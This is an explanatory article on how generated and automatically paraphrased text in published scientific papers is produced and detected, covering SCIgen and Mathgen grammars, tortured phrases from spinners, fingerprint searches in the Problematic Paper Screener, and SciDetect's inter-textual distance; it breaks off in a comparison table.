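# Detecting machine-generated and automatically paraphrased text in published scientific papers

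## Kinds of machine-made text found in scientific papers

Some published scientific papers contain text that a computer program wrote or reworded and that the named authors presented as ordinary writing. This text ranges from whole papers of nonsense to a few copied paragraphs with the words changed. Different programs leave different marks, so people searching for such papers start with some idea of how the text was produced.

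In 2013 the proceedings of an engineering conference in Chengdu, China, included a paper on e-commerce whose abstract contained a promise to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a reprint of a 2014 report from *Nature*, quotes the sentence. SCIgen, a program released in 2005 that assembles nonsense computer science papers, generated the paper. In January 2021 the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* put online a paper about predicting sports injuries that contains the words "irregular timberland". The expected phrase, or established term, is "random forest", a standard method in machine learning, and it appears correctly in the paper's title. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to such nonsensical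 rewordings of technical terms.

Both papers appeared in venues that were supposed to review submissions, and it is hard to believe that anyone who knew the subject read either text with care. Nobody ever meant anything by the sentence about spreadsheets, whereas "irregular timberland" replaces a phrase that somebody wrote and understood, quite possibly in another person's paper. A reader can often work back to the original phrase.

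### Grammars and Markov chains

SCIgen is a grammar-based generator that randomly fills slots in hand-written sentence templates. It uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, which consists of words that appear in the finished text, symbols that stand for slots, and rules for replacing each symbol with words, more symbols, or both. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each symbol add up to 1.

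Labbé, Labbé and Portet, in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, give a small grammar that imitates Churchill's "we shall fight" speech. S is the starting symbol, C produces clauses, and V and W are slots for single words:

- S becomes "C." with probability 1.
- C becomes "we shall V in the W" with probability 1/4.
- C becomes "we shall V in the W, C" with probability 1/2.
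- C becomes "we shall V in the W and in the W, C" with probability 1/4.
- V becomes one of six words, among them *sing*, *fight*, *dance* and *dig*, with probability 1/6 each.
- W becomes *seas*, *oceans*, *air*, *fields*, *streets* or *hills*, with probability 1/6 each.

The program starts from S and writes "C." Suppose it then randomly picks the rule for C that has probability 1/2. The text becomes "we shall V in the W, C." Two more draws replace V with *fight* and W with *air*. For the remaining C, suppose the program picks the short rule, then *dig* and *seas*. The result is "we shall fight in the air, we shall dig in the seas", a sentence the grammar actually produced. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of all the draws, 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6, or about one in ten thousand. Only the short rule ends a sentence, so each clause has a one in four chance of being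 the last, and sentences average four clauses.

A grammar can generate text forever if its rule probabilities are poorly chosen. For example, suppose a grammar has two rules, one that turns S into two copies of S with probability 2/3 and one that stops with probability 1/3. The copies multiply faster than they die out, and half of all runs never finish.

The Churchill grammar can produce new sentences endlessly, but it has only 17 different words, and every clause begins "we shall". SCIgen has the same weakness on a larger scale. One of its opening templates reads "Many SCI_PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for SCI_THING", where the capitals mark slots. *Rooter*, by Stribling, Aguayo and Krohn, is the best-known SCIgen paper. Its abstract opens "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control", and its introduction opens with the same template, filled with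 "scholars" and "active networks". Mathgen, a generator of nonsense mathematics papers adapted from SCIgen, fills its slots in the same recursive way. Eldredge, in *Mathgen*, admits that it has only a handful of sentence templates and adds that its style is not far from that of many published papers.

Text generated from a grammar, such as SCIgen's, is repetitive. The same template sentences recur from paper to paper, and the vocabulary is small. Labbé and colleagues counted 1,539 different words per 10,000 in SCIgen's output, against 2,178 in computer science papers written by people. Each sentence is grammatically correct because a person wrote the templates, so a hurried reader can miss the nonsense.

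A Markov chain generates text without templates, drawing each word at random from the words that followed the previous one, or the previous few, in a sample of real text. The probability that word *j* follows word *i* is the number of times *j* came after *i* in the sample, divided by the number of times *i* occurred. In 1.5 million words of Tony Blair's speeches, "majority of" occurs 246 times and is followed by "people" 69 times, so a chain that looks back two words will continue "majority of" with "people" 28 per cent of the time. Looking back further should give better sentences, but most longer word sequences are too rare for their counts to be of much use.

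A Markov chain trained on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses produced "extend tax credits to drink, honey". Any reader notices the broken grammar at once. Software that counts words has more trouble, because the chain takes its vocabulary and word frequencies from the real text. A comparison of word frequencies grouped two samples of this output with Obama's own speeches. Two samples are few, but the result is expected from how the method works. Text generated from a grammar is easier for a program to detect and harder for a person to notice.

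### Spinners and language models

A spinner automatically rewrites an existing text by replacing words with synonyms. The website Spinbot has offered this service since at least 2011 and accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time for free. Cabanac and colleagues gave it the proverb about the road to hell and got back, among other versions, "The way to damnation is cleared with sincere goals", which is clumsy but understandable. Spinning does more damage to technical terms, because they are fixed labels whose parts have no synonyms in that use. The damaged terms are a trace of the spinner, as when "artificial intelligence" came out as "counterfeit consciousness" on one run and "man-made brainpower" on another.

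When the three researchers fed Spinbot the expected phrases behind the tortured phrases they had collected, it reproduced the tortured versions. Spinbot can therefore produce them, but the test doesn't show whether any given paper used Spinbot, one of the several sites that run on it, or something else. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles* attributes the phrases to automatic translation into another language and back. A paper on logistics in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* suggests that synonym substitution is not the only cause. Its survey of earlier work looks like a string of other people's abstracts, reworded, and in one of them CNN, short for convolutional neural network, has become "Cable News Network", which a list of synonyms would be unlikely to produce. The rewriting left the accuracy figures from another abstract, such as 89.97 per cent,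 unchanged.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting the next word. A Markov chain also predicts the next word, but a language model takes into account a long stretch of the preceding text and uses learned patterns instead of counts of exact word sequences. The resulting text is fluent and grammatical, keeps technical terms intact, and contains no templates or other fixed traces to search for.

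Some machine-made text is left in papers by accident. Cabanac (2025), in *Problematic Paper Screener*, reported more than 70 papers containing leftovers from a chat window, such as the button label "Regenerate Response". Nobody edited the pasted text in these papers, or apparently even read it, so they are weak evidence of how many authors paste more carefully. References to works that do not exist are another sign of machine-made text. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid, AI-generated references.

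A language model can also paraphrase text without the garbled wording that spinning software produces. Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* quotes a 2025 report on researchers who found more than 400 copycat papers in 112 journals and demonstrated that AI-written versions could pass publishers' plagiarism checks. The 400 papers span four and a half years, starting well before ChatGPT's release, so they shouldn't all be attributed to chatbots.

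A single paper can mix several kinds of text, such as a page of SCIgen output in a manuscript otherwise written by a person. Machine-made text is not in itself misconduct, since some publishers allow authors to use a language model if they disclose it.

### From prank to misuse

Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn wrote the paper generator SCIgen as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took them a week or two between class projects, and they built on Krohn's earlier generator of school essays. The program's web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, gives its aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence", and suggests using the output to test conferences that seem to have very low standards. The three submitted two generated papers to one such conference, WMSCI 2005, which accepted *Rooter* and rejected the other.

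The conference accepted *Rooter* as a "non-reviewed paper", according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. The prank therefore exposed a venue that would accept papers without review, although people often retell it as a failure by peer reviewers to spot nonsense. The organisers withdrew the invitation after the hoax came out. The students raised about $2,400 from 165 donors and held their own session of randomly generated talks in the same hotel. They also left the program online, free for anyone to use.

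In 2010 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé used SCIgen to inflate the citation counts of an invented author, Ike Antkare. He wanted Antkare to have a high h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. *Ike Antkare, one of the great stars in the scientific firmament* describes the method. Labbé modified SCIgen to write 100 papers, each of which cited all 100. Google Scholar would index a paper only if it cited something already in the index, so he made one more document that cited only real articles, and added a reference to it in each of the 100. He then put the files on a web page for Google to crawl. Antkare's h-index should in theory have been 100, but it came out at 94, which made him the 21st most highly cited scientist by that measure. Freud was first with 183, and Einstein was 36th with 84.

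No journal or conference accepted any of these papers. The citations in their reference lists counted anyway, because the text only had to look like a paper for a crawler to index it. This weakness has lasted. Library Learning Space (2024) describes how a team at New York University Abu Dhabi gave a fictional researcher an h-index of 19 using papers written by ChatGPT. Richardson (2025) found a seller in a WhatsApp group offering to raise a buyer's h-index, and saw no sign that Google Scholar had done anything about citation manipulation since Antkare.

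Labbé found more than 120 SCIgen papers in conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013, and the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew them in 2014. It is much less clear why people submitted them. Labbé wrote to editors and authors but got few replies. One author claimed to have been testing a conference. Another person, listed as an author on the spreadsheet paper, told *Nature* that he had learned of the paper from his university.

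The reference lists are better evidence of motive than the replies. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, detected 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and found that somebody had edited the bibliographies of some to include genuine works. There is little reason to do this in a nonsense paper unless somebody wants the citations. Other authors presumably just needed another publication. Cabanac (2022), in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, points to institutions, and even countries, that pay researchers for publishing in highly regarded journals.

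Plagiarists need only to hide their copying from text-matching software, which reports the word sequences a manuscript shares with published work. A spinner breaks those sequences up. Paper mills, businesses that produce papers or sell authorship to order, need text in bulk. Cabanac and colleagues suspected that a mill was behind part of the output of *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, because many of the doubtful papers had the same five sections and the same colours in their diagrams. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the colours may match only because the diagrams were made with the same software. According to Proto (2022), dishonest journals also use generated papers, filling back issues with them to seem long established.

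### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Anyone who searches for such papers will miss some and wrongly suspect others. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the detector is meant to find, and recall is the share of all such items that it flags. A false positive is a sound item that the detector flags.

Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010), in *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, tested a program on 100 SCIgen papers and 100 papers by people, with these results:

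| | Flagged as generated | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SCIgen papers | 100 | 0 |
| Papers by people | 2 | 98 |

Recall is 100 per cent (100 out of 100) and precision is about 98 per cent (100 out of 102). One of the two false positives is a paper by the mathematician Peter Scholze with a very short abstract and many formulas, which converted badly to plain text.

Despite these excellent figures, the same program would be useless for searching the whole literature, where fakes are much rarer than in the test. Half the test papers were fakes, whereas Cabanac and Labbé estimate that computing research contains about 75 SCIgen papers per million. Among a million papers, the program would catch those 75 but, at two false positives per hundred, would also wrongly flag about 20,000 others. Its precision would fall from 98 per cent to less than half of one per cent. A method for searching millions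 of papers therefore has to match almost nothing that people write. Recall is also hard to measure outside a prepared test, because nobody knows how many true cases there are.

### The order of work

Detection starts with a guess about the kind of text, because the method depends on it. To find text from a grammar-based generator or a spinner, investigators usually search for a fingerprint, which is a word sequence or combination of several that is common in one tool's output and rare in human writing. Candidates include SCIgen's template about what many people would agree on and the phrase "irregular timberland". Comparing whole texts can also identify a grammar's output. Readers can recognize Markov-chain text by reading it. To detect language-model text, investigators look for leftover chat text or false references, or use statistical detectors. These methods are all more prone to error.

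The next step is to search for the fingerprints, which requires an index of the full text of papers and not just their abstracts. The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website opened in 2021, searches for them through the scholarly search engine Dimensions and lists the matching papers for people to check. These papers need ranking because there are more of them than people to check them. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) reports that 1,344 of the site's 2,088 suspect papers were still waiting for a human assessment in October 2021. A paper with five different tortured phrases should come before a paper with one, because a single match may be innocent. "Enormous information" can be a mangled "big data" or a phrase the writer intended, and since the index ignores punctuation,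 a match may span two sentences.

Someone then has to read the passage in context. If it still looks suspect, the reader can describe the evidence on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and write to the journal's editor or publisher, who can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper.

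## Finding papers built from a generator's stock sentences

SCIgen and other grammar-based generators fill slots in sentence templates, and the words around the slots stay the same from paper to paper. Anyone can find these words in the generator's source code, without needing an example of a fake paper. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé searched the literature for papers containing them.

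### From template to query

A person first reads the generator's grammar and picks out passages that hardly any scientist would write. *Les usines à articles et les outils pour s'en prémunir* (Labbé, 2025) gives the example of the template "Many SCI_PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for SCI_GENERIC_NOUN". SCIgen fills the slots differently each time, so the person removes them, which leaves "would agree that, had it not been for" and, from the end of the same sentence, "might never have occurred".

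Searching for complete sentences would work badly. In *Detecting Automatically Generated Sentences with Grammatical Structure Similarity*, Nguyen and Labbé give a rule that produces "The implications of", an adjective, a noun, and then "have been far-reaching and pervasive". The six adjectives and six nouns they list allow 36 different sentences, and the full lists are longer. They also found about 9,200 different sentences among the 12,100 in 80 papers from four generators. More than half of the sentences must therefore have occurred only once, although the fixed words in them recurred.

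The next step is to write the passages as a query. Quotation marks around a passage limit the search to those exact words in that order. Putting AND between two passages limits it to documents that contain both. The template above becomes "would agree that, had it not been for" AND "might never have occurred". The passages can appear in either order and any distance apart, so a long book could match with one on page 3 and the other on page 300.

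The query then goes to an index of full texts, because many of SCIgen's oddest sentences, such as the one that begins "error bars have been elided", are in its invented results. According to Dimensions' *detecting tortured phrases to unmask fake science*, Cabanac chose Dimensions because a program can query its full texts directly and because few databases cover as much of the literature. Dimensions indexes more than 140 million publications. A single query requires no software, and Labbé suggests trying the "had it not been for" phrase in Google Scholar. Cabanac and Labbé wrote a program to search for the full list, which they published in May 2021, and Cabanac reports that the screening runs daily.

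Finally, somebody has to count the matches in each paper and read the papers. A single match can be innocent, for instance because the paper is about SCIgen. Labbé and colleagues print seven of SCIgen's opening templates in their work on detection, so a search for "would agree that, had it not been for" would also find their paper. A paper generated entirely by SCIgen contains dozens of template sentences and should match several fingerprints. On the Problematic Paper Screener's website, people see which fingerprints a paper contains and decide whether it is "Problematic" or "Genuine", the two labels in the screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

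### What the search found

The search for SCIgen papers had a precision of 83.6 per cent, so about one in six flagged papers was not generated by SCIgen. It found 243 SCIgen papers, and their 19 publishers were still distributing most of them without a warning. Cabanac and Labbé estimate a rate of 75 SCIgen papers per million in information and computing sciences. In their work on tortured phrases, Cabanac and colleagues report a rate of 4.29 per million across all fields. A higher rate in computing is expected because SCIgen imitates computer science papers. Both rates are best read as minimums, because nobody can count the papers that the search missed.

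By October 2021, Cabanac and colleagues had listed 264 SCIgen papers, 11 Mathgen papers and 4 papers from a grant proposal generator on the Problematic Paper Screener.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the search wrongly flagged a paper. Dividing the 243 papers by 4.29 per million gives about 57 million papers searched. At a precision of 83.6 per cent, the search would have wrongly flagged about 48 papers alongside the 243 it flagged correctly, which is a little under one per million searched. The program that Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy tested in 2010 wrongly flagged two papers in a hundred, a rate more than 20,000 times higher.

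A search for SCIgen papers needs a very low false-positive rate because these papers are so rare. Suppose a million computing papers include 75 from SCIgen, and a search catches 90 per cent of those, or 67.5 on average. If it also wrongly flags one sound paper in 10,000, it adds about 100 false positives. Its precision is then 67.5 divided by 167.5, or about 40 per cent, and most of the people whose papers it flags have done nothing wrong. If it wrongly flags only one sound paper in a million, it adds about one false positive, and its precision rises to 67.5 divided by 68.5, or 98.5 per cent.

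An error rate of one in 10,000 would be superb for a medical test. Here it would produce 14,000 wrongly flagged papers in an index of 140 million. The same calculation for all fields together, again with an assumed recall of 90 per cent, comes out worse because SCIgen papers are rarer there:

| Papers searched | SCIgen papers per million | Sound papers wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
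| Computing | 75 | 1 in 10,000 | 40% |
| Computing | 75 | 1 in a million | 98.5% |
| All fields | 4.29 | 1 in 10,000 | 4% |
| All fields | 4.29 | 1 in a million | 79% |

Cabanac and Labbé measured a precision of 83.6 per cent, which is close to the last row. Limiting the search to computing would raise the precision but miss nonsense computer science papers in education or medicine journals.

### What makes a good fingerprint

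A fingerprint is useful if the generator repeats it, people almost never write it, and it survives light editing by someone who touches up the output. All three depend heavily on the generator. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* makes its lists public, and in June 2026 they covered four generators:

| Generator | Fingerprints | Usual form | Most papers retrieved by one fingerprint |
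|---|---|---|---|
| SCIgen | 257 | One odd passage, or pieces of one template | 109 |
| Mathgen | 5,737 | Three ordinary phrases together | 21 |
| SBIR proposal generator | 500 | Overlapping runs of words | 4 |
| Dada Engine | 49 | Single passages or words | 89 |

The SCIgen fingerprint that finds the most papers is "this may or may not actually hold in reality", with 109. Even if SCIgen generated all 109, the phrase would account for only about two in five of the 264 SCIgen papers that the screener had already listed in 2021. SCIgen chooses among many templates at random, so no single sentence appears in all its papers, and a search needs a long list of sentences.

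Many of the 257 fingerprints are distinctive enough to use alone. "Now for the climactic analysis of" retrieved 100 papers and "operator error alone cannot account for these results" retrieved 85. A scientist is unlikely to write in a serious paper that the data prove "four years of hard work were wasted on this project". When a fingerprint has two parts, one part often accounts for nearly all of its distinctiveness. "The exact opposite" is everyday English, so its query depends on the other half, "on this property for correct behavior".

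Some phrases on the list are weaker evidence that a paper was generated. A mathematician could easily write both "Suppose that there exists" and "such that we can easily", a pair that retrieved 62 papers. Any chemist describing a new material could write "This combination of properties has not yet been".

Other templates are no use for detection, however often SCIgen repeats them. Nguyen and Labbé reproduce one rule, "a novel SCI_SYSTEM for the SCI_ACT", whose only fixed words are "a novel" and "for the". Generated papers also contain whole sentences that people often write. Nguyen and Labbé found "our main contributions are as follows", word for word, in both their generated and their genuine texts.

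A small edit can stop an exact phrase from matching. Someone who deletes "actually" from "this may or may not actually hold in reality" defeats the best fingerprint on the list, probably without knowing that it exists. Dimensions offers a partial remedy, which the screener uses for some other fingerprints. A tilde and a number after a phrase, as in "hold in reality"~5, find the words within a window of that many words, so the query would also match "hold up in reality". None of the 50 most productive SCIgen fingerprints uses the tilde. Having many fingerprints protects against edits instead, because a person who rewrites five sentences of a SCIgen paper leaves about 80 others unchanged.

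**Mathgen** imitates mathematics papers, whose standard phrases are much harder to distinguish from generated ones. The blog That's Mathematics introduced it with a generated abstract containing the sentence "We wish to extend the results of [16] to monoids." The screener's list includes the first seven words, but many mathematicians have written them too. Jordan Eldredge, the brother of Mathgen's author, thinks the program shows how formulaic the language of mathematics papers is.

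Single phrases are too common to identify a Mathgen paper, so the Mathgen fingerprints at the top of the list each combine three, in the hope that the combination is rare. The most productive fingerprint combines "This is a contradiction.", "This contradicts the fact that" and "The converse is obvious." The next one includes "This completes the proof."

Suppose that each of three phrases appears in 1 per cent of mathematics papers. If they were independent, so that a paper containing one was no more or less likely to contain the others, all three would appear together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the papers, or one in a million, and searching for all three would work as well as the SCIgen search.

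The phrases do not occur independently. A paper full of proofs has many places for "This completes the proof." and "The converse is obvious.", while a short paper on statistics has few for either. Long books and theses have room for all the phrases, and some authors are fond of stock phrases. Suppose that all the uses fall in one tenth of the papers, the long ones with many proofs, and that each phrase appears in 10 per cent of those. Each phrase still appears in 1 per cent of papers overall, but all three now coincide in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of them, or one in 10,000. The same error rate brought the precision down to 40 per cent in the SCIgen example, and Mathgen papers seem to be much rarer.

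The length of the list adds to the problem. A set of 34 phrases gives 5,984 possible fingerprints of three phrases each. If each phrase appeared independently in 1 per cent of genuine papers, any given fingerprint would match one paper in a million. But about one paper in 200 would contain at least three of the phrases, and so match at least one fingerprint on the list.

Dimensions ignores punctuation, which makes this worse. Mathgen writes the complete sentence "This is clear." in place of a proof, which is fairly distinctive. But without the full stop, the query also matches "this is clear from the graph" in papers on any subject.

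The best Mathgen combination retrieved only 21 papers, which is surprisingly few. Among 140 million publications, far more than the 8 listed must contain "This is trivial.", "This is simple." and "This is clear." together. The counts probably include only papers that passed a further filter, perhaps a minimum number of matches, and should not be taken as a measure of how often people write these phrases.

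The number of matches can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the combinations overlap. A paper that contains 10 of the phrases matches up to 120 combinations of three, and one that contains 8 matches up to 56. The number of different phrases is a better measure. The overlap does help when an author edits out some of the phrases, since removing two of the ten still leaves dozens of combinations to find.

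The Automatic SBIR Proposal Generator writes grant proposals for the US government's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Its output is very repetitive. Labbé and colleagues counted 603 different words per 10,000, compared with 1,254 for Mathgen.

The screener's team collected these fingerprints from the program's output, whereas it took those for SCIgen and Mathgen from the grammars. A search is therefore possible without the source code if enough output is available. The boundaries between fixed words and slots are unknown, however, so the list uses overlapping runs of words. Six of the 500 fingerprints come from the single stretch "this in turn offers the potential for dramatic improvements in". They start and end at slightly different words, and each retrieved 4 papers, presumably the same 4. A paper that contains all six has only one suspicious sentence, which a human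 engineer could have written.

The overlap gives some protection against editing, but less than six separate fingerprints would. If an author drops the opening "This", four of the six still match. But all six contain the words from "turn" to "improvements", so none matches if the author changes "dramatic" to "large".

**The Dada Engine.** This program's list of 49 fingerprints covers a grammar that parodies postmodern theory. Labbé names the Postmodernism Generator of 1996 as the ancestor of SCIgen's family. Of the 49 fingerprints, 43 retrieved nothing. Many are boasts or prophecies that even a very careless journal seems unlikely to print, such as "I kidnapped the future and ransomed it for the past". At least four mistakenly run two passages together without a space, as in "the concept ofThe unspeakable PeE-Gospel". A normally printed text would not contain that string even if it came from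 the generator.

The two fingerprints with the most hits are "the Great White Brotherhood", with 89 papers, and "The cosmic joke", with 50. People write both phrases, so probably few of these papers, if any, are machine-made. The first is a name from Theosophy and related religious movements for a supposed fellowship of spiritual masters, and historians of religion have good reason to use it. The invented adjectives look more promising, since hardly anyone would use a word like "Sontagist", but it retrieved only 3 papers.

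A phrase that matches only papers without generated text is as useless as one that matches nothing, but someone has to read the papers to discover this. The searches that returned no papers may mean that nobody has published Dada Engine text in a journal, or that somebody has but the fingerprints don't match it.

### Papers that are only partly generated

Some authors paste a page or a section of SCIgen output into a human-written paper. Nguyen and Labbé point out that methods that classify whole documents tend to miss this. The genuine papers in their test had 192 sentences on average. Ten generated sentences in a paper of that length would be about 5 per cent of the text, too little to change its overall vocabulary much.

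A phrase query can find a matching passage even if it makes up only 5 per cent of a paper. Proto reports that after Cabanac and Labbé adapted their script to look for tortured phrases too, it found hybrid papers, which software had only partly generated.

A search can still miss short fragments, because they contain fewer templates. Suppose that it uses 50 independent fingerprints and that each appears in one SCIgen paper in seven. That is about the rate for the fiftieth-ranked entry in the screener's list, "only with the benefit of our system's" and its companion phrases, which appears in 37 papers, if the total is still near 264. The search would miss a complete SCIgen paper only if it contained none of the 50, which has a probability of (6/7)^50, or about 1 in 2,200. In a fragment a tenth as long, each fingerprint has about a 1 in 70 chance of appearing, so the search would miss about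 49 per cent of such fragments.

Requiring at least two fingerprints therefore reduces the share of short fragments that the search finds from 51 to 16 per cent, though it still finds 99.6 per cent of the complete papers. A longer list of fingerprints would improve all these figures. For distinctive phrases such as "the climactic analysis of", it seems better to accept a single match and have someone read the paper.

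A single pasted sentence can match a SCIgen fingerprint, because even when the fingerprint has several parts, they generally come from one template. The three parts of a Mathgen fingerprint are separate sentences or come from separate ones, so the query finds a pasted paragraph only if it contains all three, unless the human author happens to have used one of the phrases elsewhere in the paper. Mathgen's ordinary wording therefore makes the search miss more fragments, as well as causing false positives.

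### Missed papers and altered grammars

A reader can measure precision by checking the flagged papers and counting those flagged wrongly. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of published SCIgen papers, so the 90 per cent in the example above is an assumption.

The queries would probably catch close to 100 per cent of a thousand newly generated SCIgen papers, but that figure would apply only to unedited output. They may miss published papers whose authors rewrote sentences or used only a few generated paragraphs, or whose full text is not in the index. Another possible check is to run the phrase search on the more than 120 SCIgen papers that publishers withdrew in 2014 and count how many it finds. Labbé had found SCIgen papers by comparing whole texts. Whole-text comparison and phrase search both work best on papers that stay close to SCIgen's original output, so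 they would tend to miss the same heavily edited papers, and the estimate would be too high.

A search with high precision, where nearly every flagged paper is a correct match, can still miss more than half of the papers it is meant to find. In the example with 75 SCIgen papers and one false positive per million papers, halving the recall from 90 to 45 per cent lowers the precision only from 98.5 to about 97 per cent.

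Anyone who wants to avoid detection can change the generator, because its source code is public and its sentences are stored separately from the program that assembles them. Eldredge explains in *Generate random nonsense math papers* that Mathgen's engine is in one file and its grammar rules are in others. Someone with a text editor and some patience can therefore rewrite a template without understanding the program.

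Whether fingerprints still work on a modified generator depends on what someone changes in it. The generator scigen-physics keeps SCIgen's sentence templates but replaces some of the vocabulary with words from physics. Fingerprints made of the templates' fixed words should still match its papers, but those made of words that fill slots may not. "Motorola bag telephone", which retrieved 40 papers, is presumably of the second kind. If someone rewrites the templates, all the fingerprints taken from them stop matching. The screener would get no warning and would list fewer new SCIgen papers, as if people had stopped using SCIgen.

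Nguyen and Labbé tried to detect generated sentences even when the vocabulary had been changed, by comparing grammar instead of words. Their program builds a parse tree for each sentence, a diagram that divides it into noun phrases, verb phrases and smaller parts. It then removes the words and compares the tree with those of known generated sentences. The similarity of two sentences is twice the number of nodes (points in the diagram) in the largest part their trees share, divided by the total number of nodes in both trees. For example, "a novel framework for the development of scatter/gather I/O" and "a novel system for the analysis of gigabit switches" have 19 nodes each and share 17, so their similarity is 34/38, or 0.89, although they have no technical words in common.

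They gave the program 40 SCIgen papers as samples and tested it on 100 papers from scigen-physics and 100 genuine ones. The version that also checks for some shared words and takes neighbouring sentences into account recognized 79 per cent of the generated sentences and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the genuine ones. At 192 sentences per paper, that is about four false alarms for every ten genuine papers. An editor who already suspects a manuscript could use such a tool to locate the generated passages. It would be unworkable for searching 140 million publications, and it would need the full text of every one.

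Neither approach helps with a generator that nobody has seen. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) notes that the method of Cabanac and Labbé can detect only grammar-based papers. A language model or a Markov chain has no templates to extract. Nguyen and Labbé also call their own program impractical against those techniques and against new generators without samples. When a grammar is new or rewritten, a reader usually has to find the first paper by noticing a very strange sentence. The public can suggest new fingerprints to the screener, and a search for that sentence may then turn up the other papers that share it.

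## Comparing a whole paper with samples from a generator

A phrase search checks only a few lines of a paper. Someone who has the full text and suspects a particular generator can compare all the paper's words with those of sample papers from that generator. Samples are easy to get, because anyone can run SCIgen or Mathgen as often as they like.

### Inter-textual distance

Inter-textual distance is a number from 0 to 1 that says how far two texts differ in the words they use and how often they use them. A program counts each word in both texts, takes the difference between the two counts, adds up the differences for all the words, and divides by the total number of words. If a(w) and b(w) are the counts of a word w, and the texts are N and M words long, the distance is

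D = Σ |a(w) − b(w)| / (N + M)

For example, the texts "the program builds a paper from templates and random words" and "the author builds a paper from data and careful thought" have ten words each. They share six words (*the*, *builds*, *a*, *paper*, *from* and *and*), which occur once in each text and so add nothing to the sum. The other four words in each text add 1 each. The distance is therefore 8/20, or 0.4, which means that 40 per cent of the words in each text do not appear in the other.

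Each occurrence of a word must be matched with a separate occurrence in the other text. Labbé (2019), in *Analyse automatique d’articles scientifiques*, compares "le le chat" with "un chat chat". Only one pair of *chat* matches, which leaves four of the six words unmatched (*le*, *le*, *un* and the second *chat*), so the distance is 4/6. Word order does not affect the distance, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" are at distance 0.

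The formula needs a correction when one text is longer. Suppose someone writes out the sentence about the author twice, to make 20 words. Its mix of words is the same as before, but the distance from the sentence about the program rises to 18/30, or 0.6. Labbé and colleagues therefore scale the longer text down to the length of the shorter one. If the shorter text has N words, the corrected distance is

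D = Σ |a(w) − b(w) × N/M| / 2N

Here N/M is one half, so the doubled counts return to 1 and the distance to 0.4.

Chance still affects the distance between texts after scaling. A word that occurs once in 10,000 words has a scaled count of 0.25 in a text of 2,500 words, but a real text can only contain it a whole number of times. Two papers by one author on one subject will therefore always be some distance apart, and short texts will be further apart than long ones.

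Labbé and colleagues list four influences on the distance between real texts, from strongest to weakest: genre, author, subject and period. If two computer science papers are unusually close, they probably have the same author and subject, or one copies the other.

### SciDetect's rule

SciDetect is a free program that applies this distance to suspect papers. Tien Nguyen, a doctoral student in Cyril Labbé's team, wrote it, and Springer and the university in Grenoble released it in 2015. Labbé (2024), in *Détection d’articles scientifiques générés automatiquement*, gives the rule for SCIgen:

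1. Calculate the distance between the suspect paper and every SCIgen sample.
2. Keep only the smallest of these distances.
3. If it is below a fixed threshold, treat the paper as possibly generated by SCIgen. Otherwise, assume that it has another origin.

Adding samples can reduce a paper's distance to the nearest sample but never increase it. This applies to human papers as well as generated ones, so the threshold has to suit the collection of samples. Users of SciDetect can adjust the threshold, according to Springer's *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015).

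Labbé puts the risk of error at less than one in 100,000, presumably meaning the chance that a human-written paper falls below the threshold. That is more than good enough for an editor checking one strange manuscript, but screening the 140 million publications in Dimensions could still produce up to 1,400 false positives.

Comparing papers with one another can also reveal duplicates. Labbé's 2019 slides report that a 2009 conference on services science, with 150 papers and an official acceptance rate of 28 per cent, published four SCIgen papers and one duplicate.

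### How well the distance separates the texts

The published tests date from 2014 to 2017 and cover the generators of that time, which were mostly grammars. They don't show how well the method would work on text from a modern language model.

Labbé and colleagues compared 12 SCIgen papers, 12 scigen-physics papers, 11 Mathgen papers and 12 computer science papers written by people, along with some grant proposals and political speeches. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two closest texts into a group, recalculates the average distances from that group to everything else, and repeats until one group is left. In an example from Labbé's slides, texts A and B are 0.2 apart and join first. C and D are 0.3 apart and join next. The four distances between the pairs are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, so the pairs join at their average, 0.45.

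The clustering put the SCIgen papers in one group and the human papers in another. The mean distance between the two groups was 0.62, which Labbé and colleagues describe as clearly outside the normal range for different people writing in the same genre and period.

A mean is little evidence of whether SciDetect's rule will work, though, because the rule depends on the human paper closest to a sample. *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts* (Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues, 2014) gives the full ranges for 42 human papers and 8 from SCIgen, using two related measures. The word measure is the share of one text's words that do not occur in the other, calculated in both directions, with the larger figure used. The phrase measure is based on the best match for each position in the text, and a match counts as closer when the following words also agree.

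| Papers compared | Word measure | Phrase measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two SCIgen papers | 0.26 to 0.38 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
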